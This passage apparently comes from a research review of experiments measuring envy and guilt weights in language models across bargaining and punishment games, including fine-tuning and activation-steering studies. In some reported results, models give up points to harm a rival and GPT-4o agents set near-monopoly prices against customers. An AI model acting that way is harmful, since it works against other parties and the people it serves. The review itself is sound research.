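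Gemma's β of 0.542 also has the problem found in the earlier study. One minus an average offer of 45.8 percent gives the same number, and Gemma's offers in the paper's other conditions averaged 46 to 48 percent. The β therefore probably comes from the formula that Ross and colleagues used and would be about the same for an ordinary human proposer, even though the paper treats a larger β as a sign of larger offers.

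In those other conditions, the prompt gave the players a gender by telling the model that it was Joseph (he/him) or Kelly (she/her), and the researchers compared all the pairings. The effects were small. The acceptance threshold averaged 1.52 for male responders and 1.46 for female ones, on sums of 2 to 10, and β stayed above α in every pairing. Female proposers had a slightly higher β, which the researchers take as a sign of more concern for others. If β is one minus the offer, though, a higher β would mean that they offered slightly less.

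### GPT-4o in three games

A stronger case comes from an experiment in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, by Chen, Hansen and Lu, in which GPT-4o and a group of people played the same games. The researchers estimated both sets of weights in the same way and put the model's β at 0.67, against 0.24 for the people, and its α at 0.18, against 0.16. If these figures are right, GPT-4o is about as averse as people are to having less than others, and nearly three times as averse to having more.

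The games and the human data come from a 2024 study by van Leeuwen and Alger with 112 participants. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, one player chooses whether to cooperate, and the other sees that choice before making their own. In one version, each player gets 45 points if both cooperate and 15 if neither does. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 90 and leaves the other with 10. In the trust game, the first player can entrust money to the second, who then shares the proceeds or keeps most of them. In the ultimatum game, the proposer can offer only an equal split of 100 points or a fixed unequal split, such as 80 to 20. If the other player refuses, each gets 10 points instead of nothing.

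Each of the three games had six sets of payoffs, making 18 scenarios, and the researchers ran all 18 in each of 50 sessions. Every scenario was a new conversation, so the model had no access to its earlier answers. The researchers asked it to choose an action in each role and estimate how likely other players were to cooperate.

To turn these answers into weights, the researchers added a term to the Fehr–Schmidt formula:

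U = (1 − κ)·A + κ·B − α·D − β·L

A is the payoff the player expects, given its beliefs about the other player. B is the payoff it would get if the other player followed the same strategy, and κ is the weight the player gives to B. The researchers call this consideration Kantian, after Kant's rule of acting as one would want everyone to act. D is the average amount by which the player expects to be behind, and L is the average amount by which it expects to be ahead. The researchers then looked for the weights that made the observed choices most likely, allowing for some random error.

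In March 2026 the same team had published different estimates for GPT-4o:

| | Envy weight α | Guilt weight β | Kantian weight κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o, March 2026 estimates | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o, Chen and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.67 | not distinguishable from 0 |

Both sets give GPT-4o a far higher β than people have, but α is well below the human level in one and close to it in the other. The finding of high guilt is therefore consistent across both sets, while GPT-4o may not have unusually low envy. The people in these games also had a larger β than α, so GPT-4o shows the same order with a wider gap.

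GPT-4o's high β reflects behavior very different from people's. As first player in the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated 97 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for people. When the other player had already cooperated, it cooperated 98 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for people. It shared the proceeds in 95 percent of trust games, while people did so in 33 percent. It proposed an equal split in 96 percent of ultimatum games, and people did so in about half.

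As a responder, GPT-4o was much closer to people, accepting 92 percent of the unequal offers compared with their 91 percent. It accepted nearly every offer of 20 points or more, but when the split was 85 to 15, the worst offer in the experiment, it accepted only 54 percent of the time, while people accepted 81 percent of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models tolerate bad treatment.

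These answers also help to choose between the two estimates of α. Accepting 20 points against 80 is worth 20 − 60α and refusing is worth 10, so a player should refuse if α is above 0.17. GPT-4o accepted that offer 96 percent of the time. At 15 against 85, the threshold is 0.07, and the model was almost evenly split between accepting and refusing. An α of about 0.04 to 0.07 fits these answers better than 0.18 does.

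### A fixed habit of cooperating

Across the six versions of the prisoner's dilemma, the share of people who cooperated as first player rose with the reward for cooperating, from 18 percent in the least rewarding version to 43 percent in one of the most rewarding. GPT-4o's rate stayed between 94 and 100 percent, and raising the stated value of a point from 50 cents to $50 or $5,000 made little difference to it.

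This matters for the estimate because researchers can pin down β only if the player at some point stops giving up some of its own payoff to remove a lead. Suppose the first player has cooperated in the version described above. A second player who defects gets 90 − 80β after subtracting guilt, while one who cooperates gets 45. Cooperating is better if β is above 0.56, and no other choice in the three games requires a higher β. GPT-4o still cooperated 90 percent of the time, so the games can show that its β is above roughly 0.56 but give little idea of how far above.

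A model that simply cooperates whenever it can would produce the same numbers. The researchers raise this possibility and present the weights as a summary of GPT-4o's behavior, not as a finding about its preferences. GPT-4o's beliefs are also consistent with this explanation. It predicted that only about two thirds of other players would return cooperation, though it did so itself almost every time, whereas people's beliefs roughly matched their own behavior. Chen and colleagues call such assistants "nice but naïve".

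GPT-4o's reaction to defection depended on how the researchers described the game. With their main prompt, a version of the human instructions rewritten for a language model, it cooperated with a defector only 2 percent of the time. With the original human instructions, it did so 95 percent of the time. In the version of the game described above, cooperating with a defector means taking 10 points while the defector gets 90, when defecting would have given each player 15. A player with any positive α would defect, and so would a purely selfish one. This is the clearest case in these experiments of a model putting up with bad treatment, but it disappears with the rewritten instructions. Chen and colleagues describe the results as robust to wording, which is true of most of the other choices.

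The researchers also tested o3-mini and o4-mini, two small OpenAI reasoning models from 2025. Neither showed the reversal. They almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma or the trust game, proposed the equal split in about 1 or 2 percent of ultimatum games, and accepted every unequal offer. Both defected against a cooperator even when cooperating would have lowered their own score by only 5 points and removed a lead of at least 60, which implies a β below about 0.08. They also accepted 15 points when the other player got 85, which implies an α below about 0.07. Both weights are close to zero, as a selfish player's would be.

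Chen and colleagues write that other, unnamed frontier models show patterns similar to GPT-4o's, but o3-mini and o4-mini behaved very differently. None of the models named in these studies came out in 2026. *What Do LLMs Want?* (2026) reports more inequality aversion in models than people usually show, but this result covers aversion in general, not guilt alone. So far, the reversal has been found only in a few models from 2023 and 2024, and the best evidence comes from one of them.

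### Changing the weights by training

The team first tried to change GPT-4o's behavior with instructions. A prompt describing it as purely self-interested lowered its cooperation as first player in the prisoner's dilemma from 97 to 66 percent, but it still rewarded cooperation every time. A prompt asking it to balance self-interest with the Kantian rule had little effect on its generosity but made it refuse bad offers. Its acceptance of 20 points against 80 fell from 96 to 4 percent. These refusals would count as envy under the formula, even though an appeal to morality produced them.

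Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on examples, worked better. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o. They trained one to maximize its own expected payoff, with α, β and κ all at zero. They trained the other to weight its own payoff and the Kantian term equally, with κ at 0.5 and still no envy or guilt.

Each version learned from 400 prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. For each one, the researchers calculated the best strategy for the kind of player they wanted, assuming that opponents would cooperate as often as van Leeuwen and Alger's participants had. They then wrote out the reasoning and the answer for the model to imitate. They chose 80 percent of the examples so that other motives, such as altruism or inequity aversion, would have led to a different answer. Otherwise, the model might have learned to make the right choices from one of those other motives.

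The selfish version's β fell from 0.61 to 0.22, close to the human figure. Its α was slightly below zero. The Kantian version's κ rose from 0.05 to 0.41, near the target, while its β fell only to 0.44. These changes are large for so few examples, though neither version's β reached zero.

The selfish version learned to act selfishly in the prisoner's dilemma, but did so less consistently in the other games. As second player in the prisoner's dilemma it never cooperated, down from 98 percent, and in the trust game it shared the proceeds 55 percent of the time, down from 95. In the ultimatum game it still always proposed the equal split. It also always refused a split of 15 points for itself and 85 for the other player, although refusing left it with only 10. A selfish player would take the 15. The slightly negative α for the three games together doesn't show this, which is a reason to look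 at the choices as well as the fitted weights.

Chen and colleagues also report effects outside the games. The Kantian version's score on a test of resistance to harmful requests rose from 0.22 to 0.84. They also had pairs of identical agents set prices as rival sellers over 300 rounds, in a market where full competition would lead to a price of 1.47 and a monopolist would charge 1.93. With a prompt that stressed profits, the original GPT-4o agents averaged 1.84, the selfish agents 1.73 and the Kantian agents 1.64. The original GPT-4o, which had been the most generous to the other player in the games, thus charged the most to customers, who were not players and had no payoffs in the game.

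### Helpfulness training as an explanation

The usual explanation for high guilt is that developers use post-training to make models helpful. Raters tend to like polite, accommodating answers, and they have little reason to reward a chatbot for looking after its own interests. A model trained this way may also be accommodating in a game, by sharing the money.

The prompts in these experiments may encourage the model to favor the other player. They give the model its own payoff but no user whose interests it should protect, so the other player is the only one it can help. If helpfulness is the cause, the same model should share less when the money belongs to a user, because keeping the money would then help the user. A general aversion to being ahead would not by itself predict this change.

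The researchers who ran the GPT-4o experiment think OpenAI's training probably left the model with a preference for inoffensive answers, and they caution that its fine-tuned versions probably keep some of it. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* instead attributes the fairness it finds in Gemma to the human writing that models learn from. Learning from that writing could still reverse the human pattern, because people probably praise generosity in writing more than they practice it, which could make a model more generous than they are.

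The direct test would be to have the same model play the games before and after post-training. If helpfulness training causes the reversal, β should rise and α should fall after post-training. If the cause is human writing, the earlier version should already show the pattern. Neither Ross and colleagues nor the team that tested GPT-4o made this comparison. A model without post-training may not answer the prompt, but with an open model researchers could compare the probabilities of "accept" and "reject".

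The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Fine-tuning on 400 examples cut GPT-4o's β by almost two thirds, so OpenAI's much larger post-training could easily have raised it. But OpenAI also trained o3-mini and o4-mini to be assistants, while optimizing them for science, mathematics and coding, and they played selfishly. Either training a model to be an assistant is not enough to produce guilt, or training it to solve problems can remove the guilt. The comparison can't show which, because these models also differ from GPT-4o in size and in reasoning before they answer.

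## The case that models also mind being behind

A model that shares generously may still reject an offer that leaves it with less than the other player. GPT-4o shared in nearly every game that Chen and colleagues gave it, but it also refused offers of 15 points out of 100 almost half the time. Other researchers report that a wider set of models reacts strongly to inequality, both when behind and when ahead. If they are right, post-training has done more than make models accommodating, and an agent that gives money away in one deal might turn down a profitable offer in the next.

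The evidence that models also mind being behind comes from dictator games, a contest in which models award points to themselves and a rival, and experiments in which a model can pay to punish someone for treating a stranger unfairly. Many models gave up money or points in these experiments, but a high envy weight α predicts only some of their choices.

### Ten open models as dictators

*What Do LLMs Want?*, a working paper by three Federal Reserve economists and a Stanford researcher, makes the broadest claim. The researchers tested ten open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run), all released in 2024 or 2025: three from Mistral, three versions of Microsoft's Phi 4, Google's Gemma 3, the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick.

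Their dictator game is unusual in that Player B can turn down Player A's offer, but Player A then keeps the whole sum, so a selfish Player A still offers nothing. As a check, the economists used a "pie game", in which Player A divides the sum into two parts and Player B chooses which part to take. Even a selfish Player A should divide the sum equally, and all eight models that played it came close to doing so.

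Most models also offered about half in the dictator game. Gemma 3, which had earlier split the pie evenly, offered nothing, evidently because this game gave it no selfish reason to share. Maverick usually offered little or nothing.

The economists then fitted the Fehr–Schmidt formula to the offers, allowing for some randomness in each choice. They swap the usual letters, so α is the weight on being ahead and β is the weight on being behind, and they report both as natural logarithms. Their α of 1.303 for OLMo 2, for example, is a β (guilt weight) of 3.68 in the usual notation. The table converts the estimates for all nine models they could fit. Gemma 3 is missing because its offers never varied.

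| Model | Envy weight α | Guilt weight β |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 1.10 | 3.68 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.29 | 2.59 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 1.75 | 2.32 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 1.86 | 2.02 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 1.66 | 1.81 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 1.72 | 1.63 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 2.09 | 1.53 |
| Phi 4 | 1.82 | 1.48 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.30 | 0.17 |

The guilt weight is larger than the envy weight in five of the nine models. It is clearly larger in OLMo 2 and Mistral Small 3.2, while the envy weight is clearly larger in Maverick and Mistral Small 3.1. In the other five models, the two weights are too close, or nearly too close, to tell which is larger. On these figures, models as a group neither share the asymmetry that Fehr and Schmidt assumed for people nor reverse it.

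The weights are also very large. The economists compare them with human values of about 0.42 and 0.49, which they attribute to Nunnari and Pozzi. These values differ from the pooled averages given earlier, but every model except Maverick is far above both sets of human values. Eight of the nine models have a β above 1, so they should be willing to throw away their own money to reduce a lead. A responder with even the lowest α in the table would refuse any ultimatum offer below 34 percent of the total. The economists didn't test this prediction, because their models never had to respond to an offer.

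However, the offers are not enough to determine all three unknowns in the formula, which are α, β and the amount of randomness, λ. They determine only two rates. Offers become rarer below one half at a rate that depends on (2β − 1)/λ, and above one half at a rate that depends on (2α + 1)/λ. For Mistral Small 3.1, an α of 0.79 and a β of 1.01 with half as much randomness would give every offer exactly the same probability as the published weights do, but would make guilt (β) the larger weight instead of envy (α). The offers do support a β above 0.5 for most of these models. They are much weaker evidence about α, since a selfish dictator would also avoid giving away more than half.

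Some of the generosity may also be a mistake. When the economists asked Phi 4 to explain an offer of 40 percent, it answered that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". That is a good reason in the ultimatum game, but in this game a refusal would have given Phi 4 the whole sum. A model that confuses the two games may share out of caution rather than because it dislikes being ahead.

### How framing and steering change the offers

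The offers barely changed with the size of the sum, which the economists take as a sign of consistent preferences. The description of the game mattered much more for some models. In one prompt, the model divides the money with the user. In another, it is Player A in a game with Player B. In a third, it only advises Player A.

| Model | Advising Player A | Playing as Player A | Dividing with the user |
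|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |

These are estimates of the average offer when the prompt did not ask for a reason. Scout and the two Mistral Small models offered about half as players but suggested giving away almost nothing as advisers. The adviser prompt also includes a reminder that Player A wants as many points as possible, so that stated goal could explain the drop as easily as the change of role. OLMo 2 recommended giving away half despite the reminder, which is bad advice given that goal.

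If models share in order to please, they should be most generous when the other player is the user (last column). Maverick was, but both Mistral Small models offered the user much less than they offered an anonymous Player B.

The economists also disguised the game as other scenarios, a technique they call masking. In one, a traveler with leftover yen can sell them to a friend at a discount or exchange them elsewhere at full value. In another, a currency trader can offer a discount to an institutional buyer or close the position at the market price. A selfish player gives no discount in either scenario.

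Neither Llama 4 model gave a discount in the currency stories. In two versions of a story about a landlord who can lower a tenant's rent, OLMo 2's offer fell from about half to 22 and 6 percent, and Phi 4's fell to 16 and 6 percent. Masking did not make every model more selfish. Phi 4 still suggested a discount of about half on the yen, and Gemma 3, which gave nothing in the plain game, offered a rent cut of about 13 percent.

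People also give less when the other party is more distant, so a smaller discount for an institutional buyer doesn't show that a model's fairness is superficial. But some of the even splits may come from models recalling how people behave in a famous experiment. The economists found that the models' written reasoning often referred to published research on these games, and that masking seemed to work partly by steering the models away from it.

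Personas had less effect. The economists asked the models to imitate 60 fictional Americans, each described by details such as age, occupation and education. The choice of persona explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but no more than 6 percent in any other model's. Mistral Small 3.1 still offered 45 percent when it played an accountant named Kathleen, though it justified the offer in the language of an accountant.

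A more direct method was to change the models' internal activity. The economists gave a model pairs of prompts that were identical except that one described a "rationally optimizing" agent and the other a "fair and equitable" one. They averaged the difference in the model's internal states across the pairs, then added this average, called a control vector, to its internal states at various strengths while it played. Pushing toward self-interest moved offers toward zero, and pushing toward fairness moved them toward half. At extreme strengths, even Gemma 3 made more equal offers.

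The prompts that produced the vector all used the currency-trading story, yet the vector also changed offers in the plain dictator game. This suggests that the models represent fairness in a way that carries over between descriptions of the game, which is harder to explain by memorization alone. The result doesn't separate aversion to being behind from aversion to being ahead, however, because "fair and equitable" covers both.

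### Giving up points to pull a rival down

The models playing dictator in these games were behind only if they chose to be. In *neuralFOMO*, Pungalia, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) gave models a choice in which taking the most points meant falling behind another model. They tested GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Small 3.2, Grok 3 mini, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen 3 model.

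The prompt describes an evaluation that scores language models out of 100. The model picks one of four options, and each option adds or removes points for the model and for a named rival. The model then learns that the rival is ahead or behind overall, by a little or a lot, and may change its choice. Finally, it learns which option the rival supposedly picked and may change its choice again. The researchers used three menus of options and ran 896 conversations with each. In each pair of numbers, the model's points come first.

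| Option | "Constant gap" | "Increasing gap" | "Decreasing gap" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 7 | 5, 7 | 5, 9 |
| B | 4, 2 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| C | 1, −1 | 2, −2 | 1, −2 |
| D | −3, −5 | −1, −6 | −3, −4 |

The menu names are misleading. In the "constant gap" menu, option A leaves the model two points behind, and the other options put it two points ahead.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose B in all three menus. Each choice lowered its own score by one point and its rival's by between five and eight. Grok 3 mini chose A in the "decreasing gap" menu, even though this gave its rival nine points, and explained that the effect on the other model's score did not change its strategy. A model with an α near zero would play as Grok did.

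Claude's choice of B could be a sign of envy. In the "constant gap" menu, the Fehr–Schmidt formula makes A worth 5 − 2α and B worth 4 − 2β, so B is better if α exceeds β by more than 0.5. That would be a strong form of the familiar human asymmetry. But a model with no envy would also choose B if it liked being ahead enough (β below −0.5). No menu includes an equal split, so a model that only wanted to avoid being behind had to choose being ahead.

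The models' explanations suggest a competitive motive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet described its two-point lead as reasonable in a competitive evaluation, and GPT-5-mini wrote of keeping a favorable margin. The prompt had told them that they were being scored alongside another model, so they could reasonably have tried to finish first without resenting the other model's success.

In their abstract, Pungalia and colleagues name GPT-5-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as clear cases of pulling a rival down, but in their results they identify Llama 4 Maverick as the most envious. They describe Mistral Small 3.2 as cooperative for choosing B in the "constant gap" menu, and Claude as competitive for choosing the same option. These labels depend partly on how each model justified its choice, so the choices themselves are better evidence.

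Choosing C or D should tell us more than choosing B, because the model gives up more points to do it. When GPT-5-mini was behind, it switched from B to C in the "constant gap" menu. It gave up three points by switching and didn't improve its position, since both options gain two points on the rival. Under the formula, neither envy nor a taste for winning explains the switch. Either GPT-5-mini placed some value on the rival's loss itself, or it miscalculated.

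Maverick went further in the "increasing gap" menu, where it started with B, moved to C when it was behind, and ended at D, giving up one point to make its rival lose six. For a model that is already far behind, choosing D fits an α above 3, because moving from C to D gives up three points to narrow the overall gap by one more point. Strong envy would therefore explain at least one pattern of choices.

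Maverick also ended at D in the "decreasing gap" menu. Pungalia and colleagues call this pure envy, but an envious player who compared the gaps would take B, which gains three points on the rival instead of one and leaves Maverick seven points better off. This makes the earlier choice of D weaker evidence too, since Maverick may have chosen D because it was the most damaging option, without working out the gap.

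In another conversation, the Qwen model first chose A, then switched to C after learning that its rival had made a hostile choice. Switching meant giving up four of its five points. Retaliation explains the switch better than a dislike of having less, because option A would have involved having less from the start, and the model initially chose it anyway.

The researchers also asked the models to rate their own envy in an imagined workplace, where a colleague took sole credit for shared work, became the model's boss or cut its pay. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 mini reported the most envy, at about 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. Maverick reported the most empathy. Yet Grok had not reacted to its rival's lead in the points game, and Maverick had done the most damage. The prompt instructed the models not to deny negative feelings, and they gave up nothing by answering, so the ratings do not measure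 willingness to make a sacrifice.

### Punishing unfairness to a stranger

In third-party punishment, an observer who has lost nothing can pay to punish someone for treating another person unfairly. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, compared 1,017 Chinese adults with GPT-3.5 Turbo, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 in such a game. The researchers ran each model 1,017 times, giving it the age, gender and personality scores of a different participant each time.

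Two players earn 30 points together. Player 1 divides them, keeping between 15 and 20, and Player 2 has to accept. The observer has 10 points and can give up a set number of them, from 0 to 9, to reduce Player 1's earnings to zero. Punishment doesn't change Player 2's share. Each participant saw all 60 combinations of split and points to give up, and rated how positive or negative and how intense their emotions were before and after each decision.

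All four models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishment were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people and 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as the cost of punishing rose. The models mostly accepted an equal split but punished a split of 16 to 14 at a high rate, and larger inequalities at about the same rate. They were less sensitive to cost than people, and GPT-3.5 Turbo punished more when punishing cost more. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive to cost than DeepSeek-V3.

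The comparison is itself odd, because the human participants punished less as the price went up even though a point was worth a hundredth of a yuan to them. The most expensive punishment cost them little more than one US cent.

Punishing on someone else's behalf is different from refusing a bad offer. A responder who turns down $2 out of $10 removes a gap that would have left them with less. An observer has no unfair offer to refuse and can keep all 10 points by doing nothing. Still, the observer here has less than Player 1 in every round, so envy could partly explain the punishment.

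The Fehr–Schmidt formula suggests that envy doesn't explain much of why observers punish unequal splits. With three players, an observer's envy depends on the total of the gaps to those who have more. An observer with 10 points is five behind each player when the split is 15 to 15, and ten behind one and level with the other when it is 20 to 10. The total is ten in both cases, so an envious observer dislikes the equal split as much as 20 to 10, the most unequal one. If punishment were free and the observer felt little guilt, envy alone would lead them to punish an equal split too.

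Paying to punish can leave an envious observer worse off. If the split is 16 to 14 and punishment costs 9 points, an observer who pays is left with 1 point while Player 2 still has 14, so the total disadvantage rises from 10 to 13. No value of α would justify paying in this case. Liu and colleagues report that models leaned toward punishment even when the cost was high and the inequality was small. Together with the jump between 15 and 16 points, this behavior looks like the models are following a rule that any unequal split deserves punishment.

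The behavior of o3-mini supports this reading. Its α was close to zero in Chen and colleagues' games, yet it punished unfairness to strangers far more readily than people did. The experiments also differed in that only the punishment study gave o3-mini a human persona and asked about its emotions. Still, the contrast shows that it would be misleading to infer how a model responds to its own bad deals from its willingness to enforce fairness among others.

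Liu and colleagues emphasize emotion more. Among unfair splits, more negative emotion ratings went with more punishment, and the correlation was much stronger in o3-mini (−0.73) than in people (−0.19). Asking for the ratings also increased punishment in both people and models. People who solved a math problem at the same point did not punish more, so the interruption alone did not cause the increase.

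The researchers conclude that models use something like emotion to guide their decisions. A simpler possibility is that a model that has just written a very negative reaction to a split then punishes because that is consistent with what it wrote. Either way, the result shows that models punish more in studies where they are asked about their feelings.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same game in *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* and got a less uniform result. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and small models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, along with 54 people. DeepSeek-V3 again punished the most and largely ignored the cost. The Qwen model rarely punished anyone. The two GPT models were closest to people on average, though they punished the most unfair splits more often than people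 did.

GPT-3.5 Turbo punished far more than people in one of the two studies and about as much as people in the other, so even a single model does not consistently punish at a high rate. The teams shared two members and used almost identical rules, but their prompts, personas and human samples differed, and any of these could explain the different results.

Zhou and colleagues also tested how models respond when they are treated worse than others. They told GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 agents that some agents would get recognition or benefits for helping while others would get none for the same contribution. Average willingness to help, which the agents rated on a seven-point scale, fell by 25 to 32 percent. It fell by 19 to 23 percent when the burden of helping was unequal instead. In a simulated network of 104 GPT-4o agents, the researchers assigned an unequal burden to only a fifth of the agents,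 but most agents in the network reported unfair treatment within ten rounds.

This is closer to minding one's own disadvantage than punishing someone on a stranger's behalf is. But the agents gave up nothing when they lowered a rating, and an agent that stops helping doesn't reduce what a better-treated colleague receives. Like the capuchins that refused cucumber, the agents may be protesting their treatment rather than trying to close the gap.

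## The case that models follow a role and not a fairness preference

The same model can look selfish in one experiment and principled in another, as o3-mini did. Within a single experiment, Mistral Small 3.1 offered almost half the money as a player but recommended giving away almost none as an adviser.

One explanation is that these models have no stable fairness preference to measure. A prompt describes a role: whose money it is, who the other player is, how much is at stake, and perhaps what sort of person is choosing. The model learned from text about many people in such roles, and it produces a choice that fits the role. If so, an α (envy weight) or β (guilt weight) calculated from its choices describes its behavior in that role and won't carry over to another.

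We can test whether models follow a role or a fairness preference because the Fehr–Schmidt formula depends only on the two payoffs. A responder with a fixed α has the same acceptance threshold whether the proposer is a person or a machine. The threshold is also the same share of $10,000 as of $10, since multiplying both payoffs by a thousand multiplies every term by the same amount.

### Six models in sixteen situations

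Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, varied the role and the stake while keeping the rules of the ultimatum game the same. They tested GPT-5 mini and five open models: Google's Gemma 3 27B, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral 7B, and a 32B version of DeepSeek-R1.

The sum was $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. The model either played for itself or helped a person, and the other player was either a person or another AI, which makes 16 situations for each side of the game. The researchers ran each situation 50 times, each time in a new conversation, after first trying 100 runs and finding that the answers hardly varied. The prompts were a few plain sentences and didn't describe a personality. Proposers named a split, and responders named the lowest share they would accept, so no responder had to turn down an actual offer.

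| Model | Mean offer | Mean acceptance threshold | Envy weight α |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 33.1% | 16.5% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% | 0.125 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% | 1.3 |

The last column gives α = s/(1 − 2s) for each mean threshold s. For Llama 3.3, s is 0.0998, so α is 0.0998/0.8004, or about 0.125. Mistral's α is well above 4, the highest value Fehr and Schmidt assumed for people.

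These weights pool very different situations, and some don't match the model's behavior in any of them. For example, the table gives Llama 3.2 an α of 1.3. When the model acted for a person, it demanded half the money at every stake, which would require an infinite α. When it played for itself against another AI, its acceptance threshold for $10 was about 23 percent, which gives an α of 0.42.

Llama 3.3's low average is even more misleading. When it played for itself against another AI, its threshold rose with the stake, from about 2 percent of $10 to 19 percent of $100, 36 percent of $1,000 and 53 percent of $10,000, as estimated from Araujo and Uhlig's regression. The first three thresholds correspond to an α of 0.03, 0.3 and 1.3. No α fits the fourth, because a responder who follows the formula always accepts an equal split. In the other combinations of players, the threshold was about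 7 percent or less.

Mistral's α is unreliable for a different reason. Its threshold barely depended on the situation, but its answers varied a lot between runs and averaged close to one half, where small changes in the threshold change α a lot. The 95 percent range for the mean threshold is only 45.8 to 47.6 percent, but the corresponding range for α is 5.5 to 9.9.

### Whose money it is

The offers changed even more than the thresholds. Araujo and Uhlig estimate that Llama 3.3 offered about 92 percent of $10 when it played for itself against another AI, and about 20 percent when it advised a person. For the second figure, they assumed that advising lowers the offer by the same amount whoever the responder is. When they dropped that assumption, the estimate for advising a person against an AI fell to 7 percent.

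The table gives the estimated offers out of $10 from this fuller regression. Where the straight-line fit goes below 0 or above 100 percent, the table shows 0 or 100 percent.

| Model | For itself, against an AI | For itself, against a person | Advising a person, against an AI | Advising a person, against a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 9% | 17% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
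| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 54% | 50% | 10% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 100% | 7% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 78% | 70% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 81% | 100% | 85% |

The responder is an AI in both the first and third columns, and only the owner of the money differs, so the difference in offers can't come from a proposer expecting a person to be more likely to refuse. No fixed β can explain both of Llama 3.3's offers, 92 and 7 percent, and no β can explain even the 92 percent offer unless the model expected the other AI to refuse an equal split.

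If helpfulness training explains the generosity, a model should give away less of a user's money than of its own. Four of the six models did so when the other player was an AI. Mistral gave away more, and Llama 3.2 advised the user to give away the entire $10. Helpfulness training may explain why some of these models share, but it can't explain Llama 3.2's advice.

Raising the stake also changed the offers, but not always in the same direction. When DeepSeek and Gemma played for themselves against another AI, their offers fell from about half of $10 to about 5 percent of $10,000. When Gemma advised a person against an AI, its estimated offer rose from nothing to about 86 percent. Averaged over all roles, larger stakes lowered the share that four models offered, raised Gemma's, and left GPT-5 mini's unchanged.

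Newer models also bargain differently when they have a user to talk to. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate over $100 in a version of the ultimatum game that allowed messages. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8 Flash. An agent earned 26 percent more on average when it could consult a simulated user than when it had only a written description of the same user's preferences. The gain ranged from 17 percent for Sonnet 5 to 33 percent for Qwen3.8 Flash.

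Across the seven games that Pan and colleagues tried, the average gain disappeared when the user sent only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you", so merely having a user may not make an agent tougher. The agents seem to have responded to what users told them, which is more consistent with a stable preference than Llama 3.3's reversal is.

A model's apparent preferences can also depend on whether it chooses or predicts. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) uses a standard set of six questions about dividing payoffs to measure how much weight someone puts on another person's payoff. On average, models appeared more generous when they predicted what a participant would prefer than when they chose as the participant, though some models did not follow this pattern.

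### Three modes and the fear of refusal

Araujo and Uhlig sort the models' behavior into three modes. In "Spock mode", named after the logical *Star Trek* character, the model keeps nearly everything as proposer and accepts nearly anything as responder. In "human mode", it offers about half and refuses low offers. In "altruistic mode", it gives away much more than half. The same model can move between modes. Llama 3.3, for example, was altruistic when it played for itself and close to Spock mode when it advised a person.

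The generous offers in altruistic mode may not reflect altruism. The researchers asked each model to explain its choice, and the most common reason for a generous offer was the risk of refusal. When Mistral advised a person to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI, its explanation was that this maximized the person's chance of getting anything. The explanations often mentioned fairness too, but mostly as a way to get the offer accepted. In a revised abstract, Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the altruistic offers "actually reflect acceptance risk".

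The models' reasoning was sometimes confused. Some models appealed to tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games, although they were playing only once. Others called the game zero-sum, but it isn't, because a refusal leaves both players with nothing. The researchers also count it as an error to call a very generous split a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. That claim is defensible, because any split is a Nash equilibrium if the responder would refuse anything less.

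GPT-4o has shown a similar tendency in a longer bargaining game. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), GPT-4o agents could earn as much as people, but they made concessions to get their offers accepted, whereas people tended to seek a fair exchange.

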